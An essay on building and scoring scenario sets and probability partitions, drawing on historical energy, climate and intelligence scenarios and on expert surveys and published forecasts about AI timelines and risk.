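Part of a residual cell covers futures that the map-maker thought of but considered too unlikely to name. This part is easy to estimate by adding up rough probabilities, which might total 4%. The rest of the cell covers futures that nobody has thought of. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that standard methods assume a complete list of outcomes, which many practical decisions lack.

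Past surprises offer some guidance on how likely the outcome is to fall outside the named categories. Suppose that this happened with 3 of 10 earlier maps. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary surprise and one imaginary success to the record, which gives a probability of (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 33%. It is harder to decide which earlier maps are comparable, and few have clear enough definitions to score. The surprise rate also depends on how coarse the maps were, because a map with twenty narrow stories will nearly always miss the outcome, while one divided into "humanity is extinct" and "humanity is not extinct" never will.

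Experiments on confidence suggest that people reserve too little probability for outcomes they don't expect. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students to estimate various quantities by giving ranges that had only a 2% chance of missing the true value. The ranges missed about 43% of the time. The quantities were facts that someone could have looked up, so the figure doesn't carry over to the future of AI, but it is a reason to distrust a residual of 2%.

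Listing examples of an outcome tends to make it seem more likely, which can distort judgement but helps when estimating the probability of "none of the above". In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches for lost people estimated the chance that a missing person was outside the search area. Those who had first considered five ways the person could have left the area gave higher estimates than those who had considered the possibilities inside it. A map-maker can similarly describe five futures that would belong in "none of the above" and then estimate that cell again. If the estimate jumps from 5% to 15%, the first figure probably reflected a lack of imagination more than evidence.

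For a map with five or six broad cells, giving the residual cell between 10% and 20% seems reasonable, though no experiment supports that range in particular. A forecaster who gives the residual 17% on a six-cell map should check that this is a real opinion, because 17% is what every cell would get if the probability were split equally.

### Asking in more than one way

The best protection against a misleading division is to use two and compare the answers. Suppose one group of forecasters answers a yes-or-no question about losing control to AI and gives it 22%. A second group sees the same event as one of five cells and gives it 13%. The equal shares are 50% and 20%, so they are 30 points apart, and the answers are 9 points apart. If the drift formula holds, equal shares have a weight of 9/30, or 0.3, in both groups. Removing their influence gives:

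(22% − 0.3 × 50%) / 0.7 = 10%

(13% − 0.3 × 20%) / 0.7 = 10%

Averaging the two answers would have given 17.5%, which is much too high, because both divisions pushed the estimate up. The correction assumes that the two groups have the same beliefs and the same tendency to drift, so it is more useful as a warning than as a precise fix. Asking the same people twice adds a complication, because their earlier answers influence their later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model for online surveys of experts, with extra terms for this influence.

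Splitting the possibilities one question at a time also helps, since the probabilities people give to two alternatives usually add up to 100%. But the probabilities of cells at the end of a long branch will tend to be too low. To check for this, a forecaster can rearrange the tree so that the first question decides the most important cell, and see whether that cell's probability changes.

Probabilities that people judge separately for each cell may not add up to 100%, so somebody must check the sum. For example, estimates of 40%, 35%, 25%, 20% and 10% add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives 31%, 27%, 19%, 15% and 8%, which add up to 100%, but this assumes that the forecaster exaggerated every cell in the same proportion. Asking the forecaster which numbers are too high is better, since the exaggeration may be in the two cells with the most convincing stories.

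Such habits don't take long to learn. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies. The training covered several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What an expert panel says

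The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. One question divides the possibilities by how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that Silver devised. The figures from April and May 2026 come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last row is the remaining probability.

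| AI's impact by 2040 is comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans (level 10) | 11% | 8.5% |
| Agriculture (level 9) | 24% | 23% |
| Electricity (level 8) | 35% | 34% |
| Credit cards, or something less important (level 7 and below) | 30% | 34.5% |

Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The scale is close to a partition, though people could disagree about whether the change in a given world is more like that from electricity or agriculture. It measures only the size of the change, so extinction and paradise would both be level 10. A map of how well the transition goes would have to split that level.

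The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as an affordable system that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all of their desk work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A reader could easily conclude that experts see even odds by 2050, but the dates apply only to the 80%. Multiplying gives a 40% chance by 2050, and a partition with five equal cells:

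- by 2039: 20%
- 2040 to 2050: 20%
- 2051 to 2065: 20%
- 2066 to 2099: 20%
- not before 2100: 20%

These figures are products of medians from different questions, so they may not match any single expert's view. Experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

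Survey answers can be mistaken for probabilities, as happened with an earlier question. In 2025 the panel considered three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported a 28% chance of the slow scenario and a 23% chance of the rapid one. But the question had asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match. Someone certain that 60% of the panel would pick a given scenario would answer 60%, which is a predicted share of the panel and not the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. Asking for the best match makes the set exhaustive, since some scenario must match best, but it also puts a world with no progress under "slow".

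Readers could make a similar mistake with a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 46% expect the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expect it to spread to dozens. These figures are shares of experts, not the probabilities they assign to each outcome. If "expect" means thinking something more likely than not, the experts' average probability that the ability stays concentrated could be anywhere from 23% to 73%, depending on how confident each side is.

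### Combining the scenarios with the risks

The panel has since estimated what would follow from slow or rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June, a catastrophe means the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's chance of such a catastrophe from AI was:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
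|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a partition into three scenarios, the overall risk is the sum of each scenario's risk multiplied by its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figure as 2% by 2050. If we treat the shares from 2025 as probabilities, despite the problem with the question, moderate progress gets 49%. The slow scenario then contributes 0.28 × 1% and the rapid one 0.23 × 5%, which add up to about 1.4%. Moderate progress has to contribute the other 0.6 points, so its risk must be about 1.2%. That is possible, but surprisingly close to the 1% for slow progress. This is a reason to ask the panel about moderate progress, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because medians from different questions don't have to fit together.

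The weights matter as much as the risks. A reader who gives rapid progress 60%, and puts the risk in the other two scenarios at 1%, gets 3.4% by 2050. There is some reason to give rapid progress more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. For example, in spring 2026 the panel's own experts predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

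Very small probabilities deserve extra suspicion. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

The panel's newest results, from June and July 2026, are about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The survey gives no new probabilities for the scenarios, so anyone who wants a single expected figure has to supply the probabilities.

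### The case for leaving the numbers out

Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. They argue that managers who see probabilities will plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest, which defeats the purpose of writing several. Shell's managers did this even without numbers when they took the middle scenario as the best guess. The probability that a detailed scenario will happen exactly as written is also close to zero.

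The best-documented argument over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios followed the IPCC's publication of climate scenarios without them in 2000. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, complained in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers would have to guess the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated observations. Because the twenty-first century can't be repeated, they argued, any probabilities would be personal opinions that looked like science.

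Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) answer the general form of this objection. Every event is unique in some way, and forecasters can still learn to give more accurate probabilities for one-off political events. But most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year, and the evidence over longer periods is mixed. In forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. The AI transition has no comparable history of slow change to learn from, so Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry applies more strongly to it than to the questions in a forecasting tournament.

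Schneider still seems right that when experts don't give probabilities, decision-makers end up assuming their own. A government that spends ten times as much on one danger as on another has made a judgement about how likely and how serious the two are, even if nobody wrote it down. The objection to giving a detailed story a probability is sound, but it doesn't apply to a cell, which contains every version of the future that meets its definition. A planner can therefore give probabilities to the cells without giving any to the stories.

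The probabilities often don't need to be precise. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would prevent a loss of $40 billion in one cell. Judged on cost alone, it is worth buying if that cell's probability is above 5%. Two forecasters who put it at 10% and 40% should both support buying the safeguard. If they put it at 2% and 10%, the decision depends on who is right, so it is worth spending more time on that cell.

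## How well scenario sets outside AI anticipated events

Scenario planners usually deny that they are predicting anything, so nobody can mark a scenario set right or wrong as they would a forecast. Events can still show how good it was. When Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed old British energy scenarios in *Energy scenario choices* (2016), they asked whether each set had covered the future that arrived, and whether its makers had picked the uncertainties that turned out to matter. A fuller test has four questions:

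1. Did the outcome fall inside the set?
2. How much did the set rule out?
3. Did the planners give enough weight to the part of the set where the outcome fell?
4. Did anyone act on the scenarios, and did it help?

A set can pass the first test just by being very wide. Suppose that three planners each give a range for the future price of a barrel of oil, meaning it to contain the true price 80% of the time, and the price turns out to be $12. A standard formula, the interval score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

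Score = width + (2/α) × distance between the outcome and the range

Here α is the chance the planner allowed for the outcome to fall outside the range. It is set at 20%, so each dollar outside the range adds ten points to the score. Lower scores are better.

| Invented range | Contains $12? | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 to $6 | No | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| $5 to $15 | Yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
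| $1 to $100 | Yes | 99 | 0 | 99 |

The widest range contains the outcome but gets the worst score, because it is so wide that a refinery manager would have learned nothing from it. The formula can rarely be applied to real scenario sets, since few planners state how often they expect the outcome to fall within their ranges, but they face the same trade-off between containing the outcome and being informative. A partition is the extreme case, because it covers every possibility and its maker therefore deserves no credit when it contains the outcome.

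Planners seldom publish probabilities, so an outsider has to judge how much weight they gave the eventual outcome from other signs, such as how many of their scenarios lay near it or which ones managers took seriously.

### Shell and the oil shocks

The usual account is that Shell's planners foresaw the 1973 oil crisis. *Four decades of business scenarios* (Millett, 2013) credits them with a "brilliant insight" about what the oil-exporting countries would do. On the fortieth anniversary of its scenario work, Shell (2012) claimed that its planners had highlighted "many key world trends and discontinuities".

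Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, later went back to the original documents. Readers can check the story against the prices in Jefferson (2022), *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*.

| Date | Source | Price per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Highest price in a Shell planning study | $2.75 by 1975, $3.50 by 1985 |
| January 1973 | Highest Shell scenario, "Energy Crisis" | $6.15 |
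| January 1974 | Actual posted price of Gulf crude | $11.65 |

The planners got the direction right, and three of the January 1973 scenarios included a break in oil prices and supplies before 1980. But within a year the posted price rose to nearly twice the top of their range, and even the somewhat lower price that buyers paid was above it. A company that had prepared for $6 was still better placed than one that expected $3, so the set was useful even though it fails the first test.

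The scenarios anticipated later events less well. Most of the team expected the exporting countries to have serious trouble putting their new money back into the world economy, but they had little. In October 1974 the planners offered two long-term scenarios, one of turbulence and one of a new golden age. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, the two senior planners, took the golden age seriously, while most of their colleagues doubted it. Jefferson faults both men for paying too little attention to instability in the Middle East and preparing too late for the eventual collapse in oil prices.

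Shell gave too little weight to the possibility of revolution in Iran. Jefferson had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah would fall, and persuaded one colleague. The June 1978 scenario book mentioned a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran as a possible political "accident". The Shah fled seven months later. On a generous reading, the scenario set included the revolution, but hardly anyone at Shell was planning for it.

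Shell did act on some scenarios, with mixed results. In one from 1971, coal and nuclear power supplied much more of the world's energy. Jimmy Davidson, who ran group planning, recalled that the team's work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a gas-cooled reactor, then sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. Davidson's account is hard to reconcile with that of Wack, who remembered managers finding nothing to act on in the scenarios of that period.

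Jefferson isn't neutral. His paper is a memoir, written half a century later, in which he presents his own hunches as more accurate than his rivals'. He recalls privately guessing an oil price of $10 to $12, which was almost exactly right. The figures from scenario books with known dates are much better evidence than that recollection, and they are also the strongest evidence against the legend.

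### The climate panel's emission scenarios

Emission scenarios are easier to score because they contain numbers and scientists estimate emissions every year. The IPCC's reports have drawn on four generations of these scenarios since 1990. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared all four generations with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018.

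Global emissions stayed inside the range of the three later sets, mostly near the middle. After 2000 they rose just above the range of the 1990 set. That set's top scenario was labelled "High emissions", but its assumptions would count as middle of the road in later sets, and two of the other three scenarios assumed climate policies.

The scenarios projected regional emissions much less accurately than global emissions. The sets from 1992 and 2000 underestimated growth in emissions outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inside the OECD, emissions grew more slowly than in any main scenario of the two latest sets. The global projections looked better because these errors partly cancelled out, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons.

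Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and some researchers concluded that even the highest scenarios were too low. Schweizer and Kriegler's consistency analysis, which found too few carbon-intensive futures in the 2000 set, dates from the end of that period. Growth then slowed, and critics argued that the highest scenarios were too high.

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case that the scenarios were too high, in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*. They looked at baseline scenarios, which describe a world without climate policies. From 2005 to 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines in the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of those in the newest set. To find out why, they split emissions into four factors with the Kaya identity:

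CO₂ = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

The growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. If income per person grows by 1% a year instead of the 2% in a scenario, and the other factors match, emissions will be about 11% below the scenario after twelve years. Income per person was the main source of error. Leaving out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009 nearly removes the income error for rich countries, but makes little difference in Asia, Africa, the Middle East or Latin America.

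The 83% is weak evidence of bias. Even if the spread of scenarios had matched the true odds, the outcome would have landed at least that far from the middle, on one side or the other, about a third of the time. The income error is stronger evidence, because income in every region grew more slowly than in any baseline of the newest set.

Both studies found that emissions stayed within the scenarios' range, but they differ on whether the scenarios tended to be too high. Pedersen and colleagues looked back over three decades and found no systematic overestimate. Burgess and colleagues started in 2005 and also used energy forecasts, which put emissions in 2040 below the entire range of baselines. Both findings can be true, since Pedersen and colleagues also place the trend from 2010 to 2018 at the low end of the newest range.

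The most fiercely disputed pathway is RCP8.5, which has very high emissions. Many studies compared it with a low pathway, and readers could easily mistake the difference for the benefit of climate policy. Burgess and colleagues cite Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, who want a lower reference scenario, with about 3°C of warming by 2100. A team led by Christopher Schwalm answered that total emissions up to 2050 will be closer to RCP8.5 than to the other pathways, but Burgess and colleagues object that this requires more emissions from land use than any scenario in the newest set includes.

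The case against treating RCP8.5 as the expected course seems strong, but it doesn't justify removing a high scenario from the set, because someone designing a sea wall needs one. The critics' side also overreached when the University of Colorado Boulder (2020) suggested in its announcement of the study that emissions might already have peaked. Emissions have since reached new records.

### British energy and three kinds of miss

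Trutnevyte and colleagues examined twelve British energy scenario exercises published between 1978 and 2002. Seven gave enough detail to compare with the country's actual use of primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or petrol). Together, the seven covered the actual trend, but some were much too narrow on their own. Official projections from 1995 and 2000 varied only economic growth and fuel prices, and actual demand fell outside their range. The campaign group Friends of the Earth published scenarios that people thought extreme at the time, but they came closer to what happened than the government's 1979 forecast.

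The total hid several developments that the planners had missed, and they had missed them in different ways.

Sometimes the scenarios left out a variable. Britain privatised its gas industry in 1986 and began to privatise electricity in 1990, which changed who decided what to build. None of the exercises from that time considered privatisation. Trutnevyte and colleagues wonder whether the modellers ignored ownership because their models had no number for it, or because they thought it wouldn't matter. The scenarios also barely mention heavy industry closing or moving abroad.

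In other cases, such as Shell's $6.15, the scenarios included the variable but gave it too narrow a range. Several exercises had both high and low economic growth, but all twelve assumed steady growth, and none had a recession. The exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s assumed that fuel would stay expensive, but oil prices collapsed in 1986. The 1995 projections used oil prices of $10 and $20 a barrel, in 1999 dollars. In 2008 the price briefly passed $140, or more than $100 in 1999 dollars.

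The planners also dismissed the combination of gas and power stations. They knew that Britain had gas and that power stations could burn it, but the consensus was that gas was too valuable to use for electricity. In the 1990s companies built gas-fired power stations so fast that people called it the "dash for gas". The only exercise to hint at this was in 1982, when modellers at the University of Birmingham ran a scenario with no nuclear power and their model used gas instead. The scenario's main assumption was wrong, because Britain kept its nuclear power stations, but it still drew attention to an option that everyone else had ruled out.

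A partition protects against some of these misses better than others. If the top cell for the oil price is "above $20", no price is too high for the map, though the cell may need splitting later. A combination that planners dismissed can go into the residual cell. A missing variable is harder to catch, because the map is complete without it. For example, a grid of high or low growth and high or low fuel prices has a cell for every future, whether or not the government sells the power stations, but nothing in the grid would prompt a planner to consider the sale.

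Later British scenarios showed the same pattern. Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, reviewed more than 80 scenarios from 2002 to 2009, along with those of their own institute, the Tyndall Centre. Energy use by consumers fell from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022, and only one scenario came close to the 2022 level. None had coal, with or without carbon capture, disappearing by 2022. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

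Gharde and colleagues estimated each scenario's demand in 2022 by drawing a straight line from its starting year to 2050, which is unfair to any scenario in which demand falls late and steeply. The one scenario that came close was also the Tyndall Centre's own. The scenarios didn't underestimate every change. They put electricity's share of transport energy in 2022 above the actual 2%.

For a follow-up report with the same title, Gharde, Mander and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts what had gone wrong. Several blamed the government departments that had commissioned the studies and framed the questions. The experts disagreed about carbon capture. One saw it mainly as a way to delay regulation, while an energy modeller thought the optimism had been reasonable because oil companies had used the technology for years. The same modeller was "absolutely certain" that scenarios now contain a similar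 mistake about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Ten people with hindsight can't settle the cause, but the modeller's admission deserves more weight than the others' criticism because the modeller defends the earlier work.

### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, publishes a report called *Global Trends* every few years. The report combines trends and scenarios, and the first edition, from 1997, looked ahead to 2010. The council says it aims to prepare policymakers for a range of possible futures, without making any specific prediction.

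Before writing the Global Trends edition for 2030, the National Intelligence Council paid for an academic review of the first four editions. According to the summary in the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reports got the main directions right ("China up, Russia down") but tended to underestimate the speed of change. China, for example, rose faster than predicted in each edition. The reviewers also wanted more about crises and thought the reports had taken America's central position for granted. This assessment is hardly flattering, but it is not fully independent, because the council chose both the reviewers and the quotations.

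A forecast can get the direction of a trend right and still leave out what matters most. Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014) quotes a defender of the 2000 edition who argued that Russia was still a great power in decline, as the report had suggested. Russia had annexed Crimea earlier that year. A planner who knew only that Russia was declining would not have known whether to expect a weaker neighbour or a more dangerous one.

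Whether a scenario set anticipated an event can depend on who is judging, as the example of terrorism shows. The 2000 edition suggested that terrorists based in the Middle East would attack American diplomatic and military facilities, much like the attacks on two embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000. Nine months after it appeared, hijackers flew airliners into the Pentagon, a military facility, and into two office towers in New York. One reader could count the edition's suggestion as a hit, while another could say it failed to look beyond the previous attacks.

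The COVID-19 pandemic was a clearer example of scenarios that covered too narrow a range. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* acknowledges that earlier editions had included pandemics, but without "a full picture of the breadth and depth" of the disruption.

A hostile article in Common Dreams (2013) made the opposite complaint, that the reports hedge every bold statement and so can never be wrong. If that is fair, the reports fail the second test, but the charge is general. Checking it would mean going through an edition and writing down what would have counted against each claim.

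Philip Tetlock told The Washington Times (2012) that experts can beat chance by a good margin in the short term, but that this gets harder the further out they forecast. This difficulty applies to *Global Trends*, since each edition looks more than a decade ahead.

### Remembering the hits

Few people go back and check how well scenarios anticipated events. For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), RAND researchers collected 52 studies that evaluate scenario work in some way. Only one measured whether organisations that use scenarios do better. It found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital among British water companies and IT consultancies. This correlation comes from only two industries, and it may arise because profitable firms can afford more planners.

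The review found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios, and noted that people keep citing the same few classic business stories as proof. It also reports that scenarios handle surprises badly. In one comparison of 22 scenario studies, 11 included a sudden break with the past, and none of those 11 relied on a computer model. In 1999, an American commission looked at 20 national security studies and found that all tended to project current worries into the future.

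Classic stories are poor evidence because people choose them after the event. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* argues that historians select a tiny part of what happened and can pick the evidence that suits their view. Scenario planners also have plenty to pick from. Suppose an organisation writes 20 stories about the future, and each has a 10% chance of looking prophetic later, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the organisation then remembers only that story, it will seem to be good at anticipating events.

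The remedy is to write down what would count as a hit for each scenario before the outcome is known, and later score all of them, including the ones that led to bad investments. It helps if the person doing this didn't write the scenarios. Where nobody did this at the time, several conflicting accounts are better than one. For example, Wack's and Jefferson's memories of Shell are more informative together than either is alone.

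### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A scenario set can look inaccurate when people act on its warnings and prevent the harm it described. If a planner describes a flood and the town builds a wall that keeps the streets dry, the planner seems to have raised a false alarm. In 1981 Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European managers out of expanding their refineries. Oil prices later collapsed. The scenario probably saved money, but nobody can observe the losses on refineries that Shell didn't build.

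The same argument can also be used as an excuse, since anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the event. Testing that claim requires checking whether somebody acted because of the warning and whether that action changed the thing the warning was about.

The emission baselines, for example, describe a world without climate policy. Governments have since adopted some, so lower emissions don't by themselves prove the baselines wrong. But the Kaya identity shows that the shortfall up to 2017 came mostly from slower income growth, which was not a goal of climate policy. Successful prevention therefore explains only part of the gap. Trutnevyte and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Britain, where recession, the loss of heavy industry and the switch from coal for cleaner air all helped to cut emissions.

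Warnings can also fail because people reject them. The European Environment Agency's review cites evidence that managers may dismiss a scenario if it describes a threat they cannot respond to. The threat is then more likely to occur because it isn't prevented, so the scenarios that managers find least useful may include some of the most accurate.

A map-maker can avoid much of this confusion by giving two probabilities for a danger that people might prevent. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a flood at 30% without a wall and 5% with one. If the town builds the wall and stays dry, only the 5% can be scored. The 30% remains untested, so no one can count it as a hit or a miss.

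## How well AI scenarios have anticipated events so far

AI scenarios are much newer than Shell's or the IPCC's, but several include dates that have now passed. Some are single stories, so detailed that they are bound to be wrong somewhere. These are best judged by which of their dated claims came true, and how early or late. Others are sets that planners meant to span the range of possibilities, and the test for these is whether the outcome falls within that range.

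### A story about 2026 from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". For each year, he gave his best guess at what would follow from the year before. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the essay's accuracy with him.

The technical predictions did very well. Kokotajlo expected language models to write "notes to self" before answering, which developers now call chain of thought. He expected developers to link models into "bureaucracies" in which the models check one another's work, much like today's systems of AI agents. He also predicted that AI assistants would become common in 2026 and that the United States and China would fight over chips, though he put that fight in 2024 and it began in 2022.

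His worst prediction in the essay was that AI-written propaganda and censorship would grow from 2024 until political camps used entirely separate technology. Kokotajlo told Collier he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks outsiders can't measure the influence of bots well enough to be sure. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He was right that capable agents would arrive in 2025, but he thought companies would build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

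The essay's own author did most of the grading here, although Collier pressed him on the chip factories and the propaganda. Nobody had fixed a list of claims in advance, so there is no hit rate. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by Kokotajlo's later co-author Scott Alexander, describes the essay as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but Alexander is not an independent judge either. People remember this essay partly because it did well, and have forgotten others from 2021 that did not. Still, it got several linked technical steps right, in roughly the right years, and luck is unlikely to explain that.

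### Scoring "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much more detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The story splits into two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two would not have surprised them.

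In February 2026 the project scored its predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A pace of 100% means that reality is on schedule, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast as the story. Some of the predictions were:

| Measure | In "AI 2027" | In reality |
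|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Counting from April, for example, OpenAI took about six months to reach a valuation that the fictional company reached in two, which is a third of the predicted pace.

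The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To keep these from dominating, the project averaged within each category before combining the categories, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose that all seven predictions about computing power are at full pace, and that the other eight, spread across four other categories, are at half pace. Counting each prediction equally gives (7 × 100% + 8 × 50%) / 15, or 73%. Counting each of the five categories equally gives (100% + 4 × 50%) / 5, or 60%. The project's choice is reasonable, because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But its 65% figure depends on that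 choice, and an equally simple average gives 84%.

Even a single measure can get two scores, depending on which version of the forecast it is compared with. There was an error in the project's published graph of how long a software task AI would be able to complete. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph but 104% of the pace the project's model actually implied.

The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but some were easy to make. For example, it predicted that a company would train its AI to follow a written specification, which the project admits was already true when it published the story. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found in autumn 2025 that events were about a month behind the story, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

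### How faster progress in 2026 changed the score

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) scored the story again in August and put the pace at 70–90%. Progress had sped up, but they had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, where it had mostly been on schedule. The February and August figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

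The story's account of early 2026, which is about automating coding, was close to what happened, but its account of the middle of the year was not. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and the leading American company secures itself against professional criminals. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of the merger and judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level of security. The least accurate quantitative prediction was about public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey the project had chosen to measure it.

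The evidence on speed changed sharply in November. The evaluator METR had studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months *ahead* of "AI 2027" on this measure.

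The faster progress of 2026 changes the scenario's score on some measures but not others. In February, AI's speed-up of AI research was among the measures that lagged behind the story. By November it was ahead, and it matters most because everything in the second half of the story depends on it. Revenue is ahead too. Todd compares the story's figure of $38 billion for its largest company in September 2026 with about $65 billion for Anthropic. The Chinese merger in the story still hasn't happened, and a five-month lead on one measure doesn't make up for that.

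The speed-up estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027" had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the project inferred in November. That speed-up surprised people who had written the most detailed scenario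 available and scored it carefully. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows it down.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argues that artificial general intelligence by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" and that the American government will end up running the effort to build it. A public scorecard from mid-2026 gives these verdicts:

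| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of the essay |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
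| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives someone a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

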